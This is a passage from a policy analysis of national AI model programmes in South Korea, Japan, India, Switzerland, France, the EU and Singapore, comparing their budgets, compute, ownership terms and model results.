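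Two academics doubt that the tracks can stay separate. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports a prediction by Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University that companies and public bodies will choose the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University worries that the government will pay twice for the same datasets. Bae answers that industry often needs models that are cheap, fast, secure or specialised, and that these do not have to be enormous. He is right about the demand, but a specialised model can also start from someone else's open-weight model, so his argument supports adapting models more than training two sets from scratch.

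### Parliament and the 2027 budget

Park mainly objected to the concentration of power. He said that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become an exclusive privilege for one group, and that the government might pressure businesses to supply the private money. He also complained that the ministry had not provided the document that first proposed the programme or the draft budget it had sent to the finance authorities in May.

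Bae replied that the programme was not a presidential order. By his account, reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026), the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. But each contestant had been getting about 1,000 chips and the new programme would provide more than 10,000, so choosing the finalists would have invited accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore chose an open call and switched from grants to shares. Bae also said that the ministry had handed over every official record, although some meetings had no minutes, and that Park's office could inspect the draft budget but not keep it.

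The open call addresses the suspicion that the ministry had chosen the winners in advance. It does less about Park's larger worry that a group that wins most of the money will be just as dominant as a company the ministry had picked directly. Buying shares also gives the government an interest in a company that competes with other Korean developers, some of which the same ministry will still be evaluating.

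The government had justified the change by saying that American and Chinese progress made the contest insufficient on its own. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, wrote in response that those countries' models were already improving when the contest began, and that a strategy had been missing. His point is fair for the 95 percent target, which only made sense if the ministry expected the leading models to keep improving. Nam also quoted an industry official who wanted the new programme tied to the old one because companies had already committed so much to the contest.

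The money comes from a new Future Response Fund, which the government designed to even out swings in tax revenue and pay for long-term investments. The fund can buy shares and make loans as well as give grants. *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 "국회 통제 필요"* (박, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both main parties asked for tighter control over it in August, and that some in the opposition People Power Party feared it would become the government's pocket money. President Lee Jae Myung still listed the 4.7 trillion won in his November budget speech (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*).

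The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The parties agreed to cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won and to reduce the share that the government can reallocate alone from 30 to 20 percent. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) does not specify which programmes lost money, so the frontier programme's 4.7 trillion won may have been cut. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that lawmakers had settled disputed items in a subcommittee that kept no record.

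Ryu had promised to open the call for applicants as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients as early as February 2027. As of 5 December, it was not clear whether the call had opened.

### Does elimination spread resources too thinly?

Ryu says the companies and experts he consulted agreed that dividing the chips among several teams would not close the gap with the frontier. The contest's chip allocations support this view. In the first half of 2026, four teams had about 768 B200 chips each, or roughly 3,070 in all. In the second half, three teams have about 1,000 each. Removing Motif gave each remaining team 30 percent more chips, but the total hardly changed. Eliminating teams can concentrate a fixed supply only slowly, and even two finalists sharing 3,000 chips would have 1,500 each.

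How much this matters depends on the goal. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, one team's allowance for six months comes to:

1,000 chips × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A team cannot put all of that computing power into a single run, but MBZUAI's K2 Horizon flagship, which also scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, used only about 15 percent as much. The contest therefore gives each team enough computing power for a good open-weight model but not enough to compete with companies that can use ten times as many chips, a shortfall that changing the scoring rules would not fix.

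Chips cannot explain the differences among the Korean teams either. Motif led the index by ten points after half a year in the project, and two of the companies it beat are large groups with far more money. Its people or methods were presumably better suited to those tests. Motif's result is the best argument for holding a contest, because it was not among the original five. If the ministry had backed only one company in June 2025, it would almost certainly have chosen a better-known one and learned much less about what smaller teams could do.

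The contest also has drawbacks that do not appear in the chip totals. Each team assembles its own data and repeats experiments its rivals have already done. Evaluations every six months reward teams that have a model ready to show, which discourages slower and riskier work. The industry official Nam quoted said people had worried from the start that eliminated companies would look technically weak, a serious matter for a start-up looking for customers. But the official also credited the project with enlarging the pool of skilled people.

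A sensible compromise would use a short, cheap contest to find capable teams and then give most of the chips to one or two of them. The ministry's first plan for the frontier money was close to this. The open call keeps some of the benefit, since officials intend to consider the contest results and may give the finalists priority. But outsiders can also apply, so Motif or Naver could in principle return.

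The timetable undermines it, however. One of the contest's expert judges told 이 that companies were bound to be confused, because applications for the new frontier programme were due to open in December, two months before the contest chose its finalists. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage must decide this winter where to put their best researchers. The contest offers them another year with about 1,000 chips, while the frontier programme offers 10,000 faster ones under rules the ministry has yet to write.

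## Subsidies and shared computing in Japan and India

Most state-supported developers in Japan and India get less from the government than the Korean teams do, and have fewer obligations to it. The state pays part of the computing bill, or lets a team use a public supercomputer, and the team keeps its model. Because the awards are small, officials can back a dozen or more teams at once without dropping one so that another can continue. But small awards rarely pay for a large model, and Japan has now started a far bigger project in which a public agency plans to own the result.

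### How GENIAC pays

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) launched the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. According to the OECD's *GENIAC* (2026), the programme should reduce Japan's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure and speed up work on Japanese-language and specialised models. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public agency that funds industrial research, runs the competitions and pays the grants. The programme is now in its fourth cycle, for which METI and NEDO chose 16 projects in June 2026 (METI, *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026).

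NEDO's call for applicants, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), sets out the terms of that cycle. NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller one's. Large companies can claim only for computing and data preparation, while smaller ones can also claim for supplies, some travel and other outside work. Projects normally last six months. A team can ask for up to a year only if it trains its model from scratch and tries it out with users.

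The budget is about ¥10 billion ($62 million), with no ceiling on any one project. Split evenly among 16 projects, it would provide ¥625 million each. A small company covers a third of its project's cost itself, which would bring the total to about ¥940 million ($5.8 million). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent roughly 530 Nvidia H200s for six months, with nothing left for data. A team in the Korean contest has free use of about 1,000 newer chips for the same period.

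METI's information policy bureau makes the first selection, NEDO makes a second, and a NEDO committee makes the final decision. Applicants have to set measurable performance targets, show that they can get the chips they need, and prove that their staff have trained models on large clusters. Reviewers also consider the past results of returning participants. A team earns extra points for testing its model in a customer's business during the project, and more if the customer is abroad. It can also earn points for promising pay rises.

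NEDO deliberates in private and does not answer questions about its reviews, but it publishes the reviewers' names and tells unsuccessful applicants why it turned them down. It does not publicly rank applicants' models, a practice that caused much trouble in South Korea. Rejected companies can apply again in the next cycle.

The state asks for fairly little in return. Teams must share what they learned, for example in blog posts or talks, but they do not have to publish their data, code or models. Companies keep their intellectual property, although the grant rules can require them to hand over part of any profit. Some early projects were more open. In the first cycle, the start-up ABEJA promised to publish its source code, model and know-how, according to METI.

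NEDO also requires companies to prevent leaks by restricting access to core technology, rewarding the staff who have that access so that they stay, and getting confidentiality pledges from those who leave. A company therefore has to explain to its competitors how it built a model while keeping the valuable parts secret, and it largely decides for itself which parts those are.

### PLaMo, LLM-jp and the public supercomputer

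PLaMo-100B shows what a GENIAC grant could produce in the first cycle. Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, trained this 100-billion-parameter model from scratch. The company's 2024 technical report, *PLaMo-100B*, gives the training set as 2 trillion tokens, which implies:

6 × 100 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the compute that went into Falcon-180B a year earlier. Much of the report is about keeping such a run stable. The engineers rescaled some numbers inside the attention mechanism before comparing them (QK normalisation) and added a small penalty that stops the model's raw output scores from growing too large (z-loss). Both methods make sudden jumps in the training loss less likely. The engineers then trained the model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

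The report describes the model as competitive with GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best, on tasks specific to Japanese. NEDO's result sheet for the project, *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, reports that the model outscored GPT, Claude and Llama models on Jaster, a Japanese benchmark made up of public datasets. Because the datasets are public, developers can easily train on very similar questions, and a lead on Jaster is weak evidence of how well a model holds a long conversation or writes code. The project also tested the early stages of training a model with 1 trillion parameters. Preferred Elements did not turn that into a finished product, but its engineers learned how to run a training job of that size.

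Japan also has an academic project, LLM-jp, at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. It began in 2023 as a study group on language models and had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies by 2024. The institute publishes its models with their training data and code, much as MBZUAI does in Abu Dhabi. In December 2024 it released a model with 172 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The training used nearly twice as much compute as PLaMo-100B. GENIAC paid for the first part of the computing, and the education ministry's budget covered much of the rest.

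According to the institute, the model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 two years earlier, so the new model was not a commercial threat. LLM-jp is valuable mostly because researchers can use it to study how a Japanese model learns from known data, which they cannot do with PLaMo or any American model.

Teams can also apply for time on ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research. ABCI (2026) announced a programme for developers of frontier models, which it defines as models with advanced reasoning and general abilities. A team must reserve at least 32 nodes, in principle between July 2026 and the end of March 2027. Each node of the current machine has eight H200s, so the minimum is 256 chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for the full nine months, these chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as it took to train the K2 Horizon flagship. A capable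 academic team could train a respectable model there if it wasted very little of its reserved time.

### Noetra, the new national company

Many companies have not tried to train models from scratch. The start-up Asilla, for example, is using GENIAC money to make a model that understands security-camera footage. It has 8 million clips of unusual events that no foreign developer has, but the project sheet, NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, shows that it will use them to train versions of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. This is sensible for Asilla because it saves the cost of teaching a model language and ordinary vision, but it is awkward for a programme that is supposed to reduce dependence on other countries.

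NEDO accepts the criticism. In the plan for its new project, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, it argues that if Japanese specialist models are built on foreign ones, foreign companies' business strategies will determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses. It also wants a model that manufacturers can trust with their factory data. A company can keep its data private by running an open-weight foreign model on its own servers, but it cannot be sure that the developer will publish the next version.

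The government is backing Noetra, a joint-stock company formerly called 日本AI基盤モデル開発 (roughly "Japan AI Foundation Model Development"). NEDO chose both Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, according to its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*. Noetra develops and supplies the models, while AIST leads the more exploratory research with partners in Japan and abroad.

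Noetra's shareholders are private. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in total, according to Honda's joint release, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. They include banks, steelmakers and most of the major Japanese robotics companies. The chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank. Preferred Networks has also invested, and its chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, leads model development. Engineers from the PLaMo team are joining him on secondment, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). GENIAC has already helped here, since Noetra would have had trouble hiring a team in Japan with that experience in 2023.

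METI announced ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) for the project on 30 June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. This amount covers only the current fiscal year and is almost 39 times the budget of GENIAC's fourth cycle. The total could reach ¥1 trillion over five years, with later payments depending on progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026).

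Noetra differs most from the earlier schemes in ownership. GENIAC subsidises a company's own project, whereas NEDO commissions this one and pays for it. Japanese law usually lets a contractor keep inventions from state-funded research, but NEDO plans to hold the intellectual property from the main development work itself, according to its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026). It is doing so that the model can serve as infrastructure for many companies and not become one company's monopoly. The usual rule still applies to the exploratory research.

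This arrangement helps explain how Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which compete in industrial robots, could all buy shares in the same developer, since none of them can deny the others access to the model. It also gives them less reason to contribute their best data or people, because their rivals will get the same model. Some other investors, including NEC, Rakuten and Sakana AI, develop their own language models.

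The winning bid, summarized in NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, includes a promise to release trained weights within Japan while the project is still running. A Japan-only release would be narrower than the usual open-weight release, and the limit may be hard to enforce once hundreds of companies have copies.

### Noetra's schedule and its doubters

Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026 and for now uses computers operated by Japanese providers. It plans to build its own data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with construction starting in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. By then, Nvidia expects to be selling a newer generation. SoftBank has said it will provide AI infrastructure, so it could be both a shareholder and a paid supplier.

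The hardware may also use up most of the budget. At about $285,000 per chip, the price South Korea has budgeted, 27,500 chips would cost $7.8 billion, well over the ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) that Japan may spend on the whole project. Noetra may pay less per chip or use its shareholders' money, but it will have little public money left for other expenses.

The joint release sets out three stages. Noetra starts with a reasoning model that understands Japanese well. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands space and the physical properties of objects. Officials call the use of such models in robots, vehicles and factories "physical AI". Under METI's evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), the first-stage model should only match the open models that Japanese companies already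 use. METI had not yet chosen other performance targets when it published the plan in April.

METI wants Noetra to release weights for at least one model every fiscal year from 2026, so the first should be out by the end of March 2027. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* gives a later expected date for the first model, fiscal 2027. Outside experts assess the project every year and can recommend changing or ending it, and METI also checks it every quarter.

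Some of the other targets would be easy to meet without a good model. METI wants 80 percent of the companies working on physical AI to use Noetra's models by fiscal 2030, but it counts only companies that receive state support. The ministry could reach 80 percent by requiring grant recipients to use the model. It also hopes to cut yearly carbon dioxide emissions by around 60 million tonnes by 2035, which matters because the project draws on Japan's green transition bonds. METI calculated that figure by taking international estimates of how much AI in general might cut emissions and applying them to Japan, so it is not a forecast of this model's effect.

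The Next Web doubts that a consortium this large will turn its money into a working product, and notes that earlier Japanese attempts at a national chatbot found few users. Tamba does not dispute that Japan missed the chatbot race, but calls robots its last chance to matter in AI. Japan has close to 70 percent of the world market for industrial robots. According to GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026), Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, conceded at the project's launch that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models. He said it must not lose in physical AI because it is so short of workers.

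Reiko Akiike of Boston Consulting Group Japan has a more basic complaint about the government's strategic investments in general. In Jiji Press' *Boston Consulting Exec Urges Japan to Clarify Purpose of Investment*, she supports spending on AI but asks whether Japan will accept whatever domestic AI can do or wants it to reach a proper position in the world. The official papers on Noetra include both aims. Its first model only has to match models that are already free, yet METI expects Japan to win more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots by 2040. Getting from one to the other will take a great deal of progress, much of which depends on data from factories that Noetra does not own.

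### The IndiaAI Mission

India's programme is closer to GENIAC, with more emphasis on making chips cheap for everyone. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹103.72 billion (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Japan is giving Noetra nearly twice that in a single year. The mission also pays for datasets, training courses and start-up finance, and less than half of its budget is for computing.

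Private data-centre companies bid to supply most of the chips, and the mission lists the accepted prices on a portal. Approved start-ups, universities and public bodies rent what they need, and the mission pays up to 40 percent of the bill. The government puts the average price to users at ₹65 an hour, or a little over 70 cents. This arrangement lets India build a pool quickly without the government buying most of the hardware, which soon goes out of date. The original goal was 10,000 GPUs, and the pool had passed 38,000 by the end of 2025. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000 in February 2026. India also expects the supercomputer that G42 has agreed to deploy there.

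The mission runs a separate selection process for large models. It chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam in April 2025 and three more start-ups, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, a month later. In September it added eight more teams, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Their projects range from general language models to speech and medicine.

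In return, the state gets models that Indian companies and ministries can use, and possibly equity in the developers, since the mission's terms provide for equity as well as grants. The developers keep their models, as in GENIAC. A stake in a successful company could repay the subsidy many times over, which a Japanese grant is unlikely to do.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam trained two models from scratch, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion. It presented them at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and published their weights the next month under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Like K2 Horizon, they use only some of their parameters for each token, about 10 billion in the larger model. Sarvam says it trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and multilingual material, and the larger one on 12 trillion. Both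 models cover English and the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution.

In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model did about as well in mathematics and coding as foreign open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, placed it well behind the leading Chinese open-weight models, but its index uses English and so does not measure what Sarvam was mainly trying to do.

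BharatGen started with a smaller text model, Param-1, which has 2.9 billion parameters and handles only Hindi and English. Indian-language text made up a quarter of its training data. Param2, which BharatGen presented at the same summit as Sarvam's models, has 17 billion parameters and covers the 22 languages. Most of the published scores for both models come from BharatGen itself, so it is hard to compare them with Sarvam's. The mission has awarded the group ₹988.6 crore (about $110 million), more than the whole budget for GENIAC's fourth cycle, to work up to a model of 1 trillion parameters.

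Language affects cost as well as quality. Developers usually choose a model's tokens from strings of letters that are common in their data. If most of the data is English, an English word is often a single token, while a Tamil or Hindi word breaks into several. The same sentence therefore takes longer to process in Tamil or Hindi, and it costs more because providers charge by the token. Sarvam and BharatGen both designed their tokens for Indian scripts. For a service that answers millions of farmers or patients, using fewer tokens may matter more than scoring a few points higher on a mathematics test.

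### What the Indian subsidy is worth

For Sarvam's training run, the mission provided access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million GPU-hours, and a subsidy of about ₹99 crore. If the subsidy covered 40 percent of the bill, the full bill was ₹247 crore, or ₹138 per GPU-hour, of which Sarvam paid ₹83. That rate is higher than the advertised average of ₹65, probably because the average includes weaker chips.

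The larger model's training compute comes to:

6 × 10.3 × 10⁹ active parameters × 12 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run would take around 515,000 GPU-hours. The table prices those hours in three ways, converting at ₹90 to the dollar. The market price of $2.50 an hour is the lower end of the range that Vaishnaw quoted when he announced the scheme's first prices.

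| Price | Per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Market | ₹225 ($2.50) | ₹11.6 crore ($1.3 million) |
| Indian supplier's price before subsidy | ₹138 ($1.53) | ₹7.1 crore ($0.8 million) |
| Sarvam's price after subsidy | ₹83 ($0.92) | ₹4.3 crore ($0.5 million) |

Competitive bidding saved more than the subsidy did. The government pooled demand for tens of thousands of chips and made suppliers compete for it, which brought the price nearly 40 percent below the market rate before any subsidy. Suppliers may not be able to keep offering such prices, especially when they want to replace their chips. Both India and Japan also depend on American companies continuing to supply chips under US export rules.

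The run would have used only about 3 percent of Sarvam's chip hours. Real runs are less efficient than this estimate assumes, and the company also had to train the smaller model, try out ideas, generate data and do the reinforcement learning. Even so, a shortage of chips probably did not limit Sarvam's model to 105 billion parameters. Its size may instead reflect the scarcity of good data in Indian languages and a young team's reasons to start with a model it could finish.

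Critics have been harsh about results so far. When Sarvam released an earlier model, Sarvam-M, in May 2025, the investor Deedy Das called it embarrassing that only 23 people had downloaded it in two days, though early download counts are a poor test. People also argued about whether a model built on a French one counted as Indian. Sarvam described Sarvam-M as a stepping stone, and it trained two models from scratch within a year, which supports that description.

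A more serious objection is that a budget like India's cannot produce models that compete with the best. Vaishnaw replied at Davos in January 2026 that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters can do about 95 percent of the work people need. He is probably right for tasks like answering questions about a pension in Marathi. His argument is less convincing for programming and research, where companies pay a lot for the strongest model they can get. It also seems inconsistent with paying BharatGen to aim for 1 trillion parameters.

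Japan and India have each chosen aims that suit their existing strengths. Japanese manufacturers own machines and production data that foreign AI companies would find hard to copy, but a robot's model becomes useful only after years of work on the robot itself. India has hundreds of millions of people whom English-centred models serve badly, and it can reach them with cheap models now. India's bet is smaller, and its results will be clear sooner, because people will either use the models or stay with foreign ones, which are also improving in Indian languages.

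## Public research and part-public financing in Europe and Singapore

The Japanese and Indian governments mostly pay other organisations to train models. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre train a model themselves, and Singapore has given a similar job to a public research programme. France has Mistral, a private company with public bodies among its minority shareholders and governments among its customers, but no public training project of comparable size. The European Union supports a research consortium and a fund that buys shares, but it wants to put far more money into data centres.

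### How Switzerland built Apertus

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus (Latin for "open") on 2 September 2025. Their launch announcement, *Apertus* (2025), describes it as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues' technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English. They used Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, which has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Training the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of these chips over several months.

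The team put the larger model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. Together these figures show how fast the chips really worked:

6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (6 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

That is a little under a third of the chip's advertised peak, and even this is somewhat overstated because the 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime. Alps had never run a job this large, and the engineers had to fix slow file storage, a faulty graphics driver and an operating system that sometimes took memory the GPUs needed. The 70-billion-parameter model used nearly three times as much compute as MBZUAI's K2 Horizon flagship did a year later.

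The team was unusually strict about data. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the parts automated crawlers should leave alone. The researchers applied the opt-outs that site owners had posted by January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years as well. They also used a "Goldfish" training method, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation to keep the model from learning whole passages word for word. They published the weights, intermediate versions, training code and scripts for rebuilding the dataset.

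### Results and users

The table compares the larger Apertus with three other models, using scores (in percent) from the Apertus team's own tests. EuroLLM, an EU-funded research model, was tested in a preview version. The versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama were at least eight months old when Apertus came out.

| Test | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
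| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 38.0 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts allowed (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 75.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus did well on multilingual common sense but badly on mathematics and code, where EuroLLM beat it with less than a third of the parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which improves those skills.

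The result on local knowledge is less favorable to Apertus. The team wrote a test about Switzerland in five languages, including Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages. Before any training on conversations, the larger Apertus scored 60.2 percent and Qwen2.5 72B scored 72.7, although Qwen's Chinese developer had probably paid little attention to Switzerland. Training a model on many languages evidently does not ensure broad factual knowledge, and a general model with better training picks up plenty of local knowledge along the way.

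Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) dates the successor, Apertus 1.5, to 24 July 2026. It extends the first models. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, with about an eighth of the original compute, and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. Apertus can now take in images and audio, handle four times as much text at once and reason before it answers, although it cannot use software tools while reasoning. The team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027.

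Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over 100 derivative versions. Companies in the article disagree about its quality. Artificialy, a firm in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages, but its language specialist Federico Magnolfi estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus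 in a search tool for the city's residents but has not yet used it for a client. Its main complaint is that the model's answers don't stick closely enough to the source documents.

### Mistral and the French state

The French government's support for Mistral was at first political. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, which Mistral was also lobbying against. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders, had been France's minister for digital affairs. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation and states in its headline that Mistral wants to count in industry as well as in his speeches.

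Governments also buy from Mistral. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Luxembourg signed a partnership in June 2025, under which Mistral agreed to open offices there and the government agreed to adopt AI within the state, according to the Luxembourg Government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) mentions a separate defence ministry contract for the country's armed forces. Luxembourg also bought shares in Mistral in September 2026. A government that owns shares in Mistral also benefits as an investor when it picks the company over a competitor, which puts other bidders at a disadvantage.

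The public shareholdings are probably small. Mistral raised €3 billion in that round at a valuation of more than €21 billion:

€3 billion ÷ €21 billion ≈ 14 percent

Together, the investors in the round therefore bought at most about 14 percent of Mistral. The French public bank Bpifrance already held shares because it had also invested in the 2025 round. But the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the 2025 round and became the main shareholder with 11 percent, according to École Polytechnique, where some of Mistral's founders studied. ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

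The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the 2026 round, is only partly public. EQT, the Swedish investment firm that manages it, lists the European Commission as a founder alongside insurers, banks, foundations and a Danish state fund, with a target of about €5 billion. The European Innovation Council, the EU body behind the fund, describes a market-based approach "without controlling market outcomes", and EQT selects the investments. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, who work for EQT, explain the purchase of Mistral shares as a way to let strategic companies grow with European capital. Their firm manages the investment, so they are hardly neutral, but their account suggests that no ministry chose Mistral directly.

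Unlike an ordinary investor, the fund requires companies it supports to keep most of the value they create, including intellectual property, in the EU or in countries associated with its research programme, according to Science|Business' *Swedish investment firm EQT has been appointed manager*. The fund also prefers to sell its shares to European buyers. If an American company tried to buy Mistral, the requirement could matter more than the size of the fund's stake.

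Mistral fits the description of a national champion in several ways. France's president promotes it, ministers have argued for rules that suit it, the army buys from it, and the public investment bank, Bpifrance, keeps investing in it. Bpifrance is also a partner in a planned data-centre campus near Paris, along with Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX.

Mistral is more accurately called a European champion than a French one. The French state does not control it and apparently does not set its technical goals. Most of its funding is private, and much is foreign. Luxembourg and the European Commission have also invested, presumably not to advance French interests. Mistral would have a business without public contracts, since its customers include more than 125 large companies, among them Airbus and HSBC. The French state mainly gives Mistral preference, which is hard to price. For example,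 a defence contract reassures a cautious bank more than a few percent of extra capital would.

### The EU's joint projects

The EU's main joint research effort is OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 and runs for three years. About twenty universities, companies and supercomputing centres aim to build open models for all the EU's official languages and some others. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. The budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU's Digital Europe Programme provides €20.6 million.

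If OpenEuroLLM's partners shared the money equally, each would have less than €2 million for three years, enough for a handful of researchers. That figure excludes computing time on the EU's shared supercomputers, so the number of partners is a better reason for doubt than the budget. Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, questioned at the start whether such a large consortium could be as focused as a private company. Apertus also had many contributors, but nearly all worked in Switzerland and three institutions ran the project. OpenEuroLLM's early releases were reference models with about 2 billion parameters each, for comparing training data in different languages, which is useful groundwork but still far from a 70-billion-parameter model.

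In October 2025 the Commission also announced a more ambitious effort, the Frontier AI Initiative, to bring together Europe's laboratories, companies and computers. In early 2026 it opened a contest for an open European model with at least 400 billion parameters, with time on the public supercomputers as the prize. A model of that size could be a serious one, but the parameter count alone is an odd requirement, because K2 Horizon's flagship is nearly as large and took less compute than Apertus.

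The largest sums are for infrastructure. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU's InvestAI plan has a headline figure of €200 billion, and that in July 2026 the Commission opened tenders for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. The Commission hopes they will attract more than €30 billion in investment. Neither figure is a budget like Korea's, because both depend on private investors. The sites are not expected to open before 2027 or 2028. Until then, OpenEuroLLM and the contest's winners must share supercomputers with Europe's other scientists.

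### SEA-LION in Singapore

Hundreds of millions of people in Southeast Asia speak Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino and other languages that early American models handled poorly. AI Singapore, a national research programme, began SEA-LION ("Southeast Asian Languages in One Network") to handle them better. In December 2023 the government put S$70 million (about $52 million) into a two-year programme for language models that included SEA-LION.

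AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from scratch on about a trillion tokens. Training the larger one took less than a hundredth of the compute used for Apertus 70B. Better foreign models soon became free to download, and the team switched to adapting those. It also worked with native speakers to build tests, which may prove as valuable as the models because developers in Jakarta or Bangkok can use the tests to choose between any models, including foreign ones.

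One recent version of AI Singapore's model is built on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that his team chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. He also acknowledged that a fully open developer has to do without some data, which makes its model weaker.

### What a small budget buys

South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of state equity into its frontier programme in 2027. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, has CHF 20 million in funding for four years, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

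| Programme | Budget | Period | Share of the Korean sum |
|---|---|---|---|
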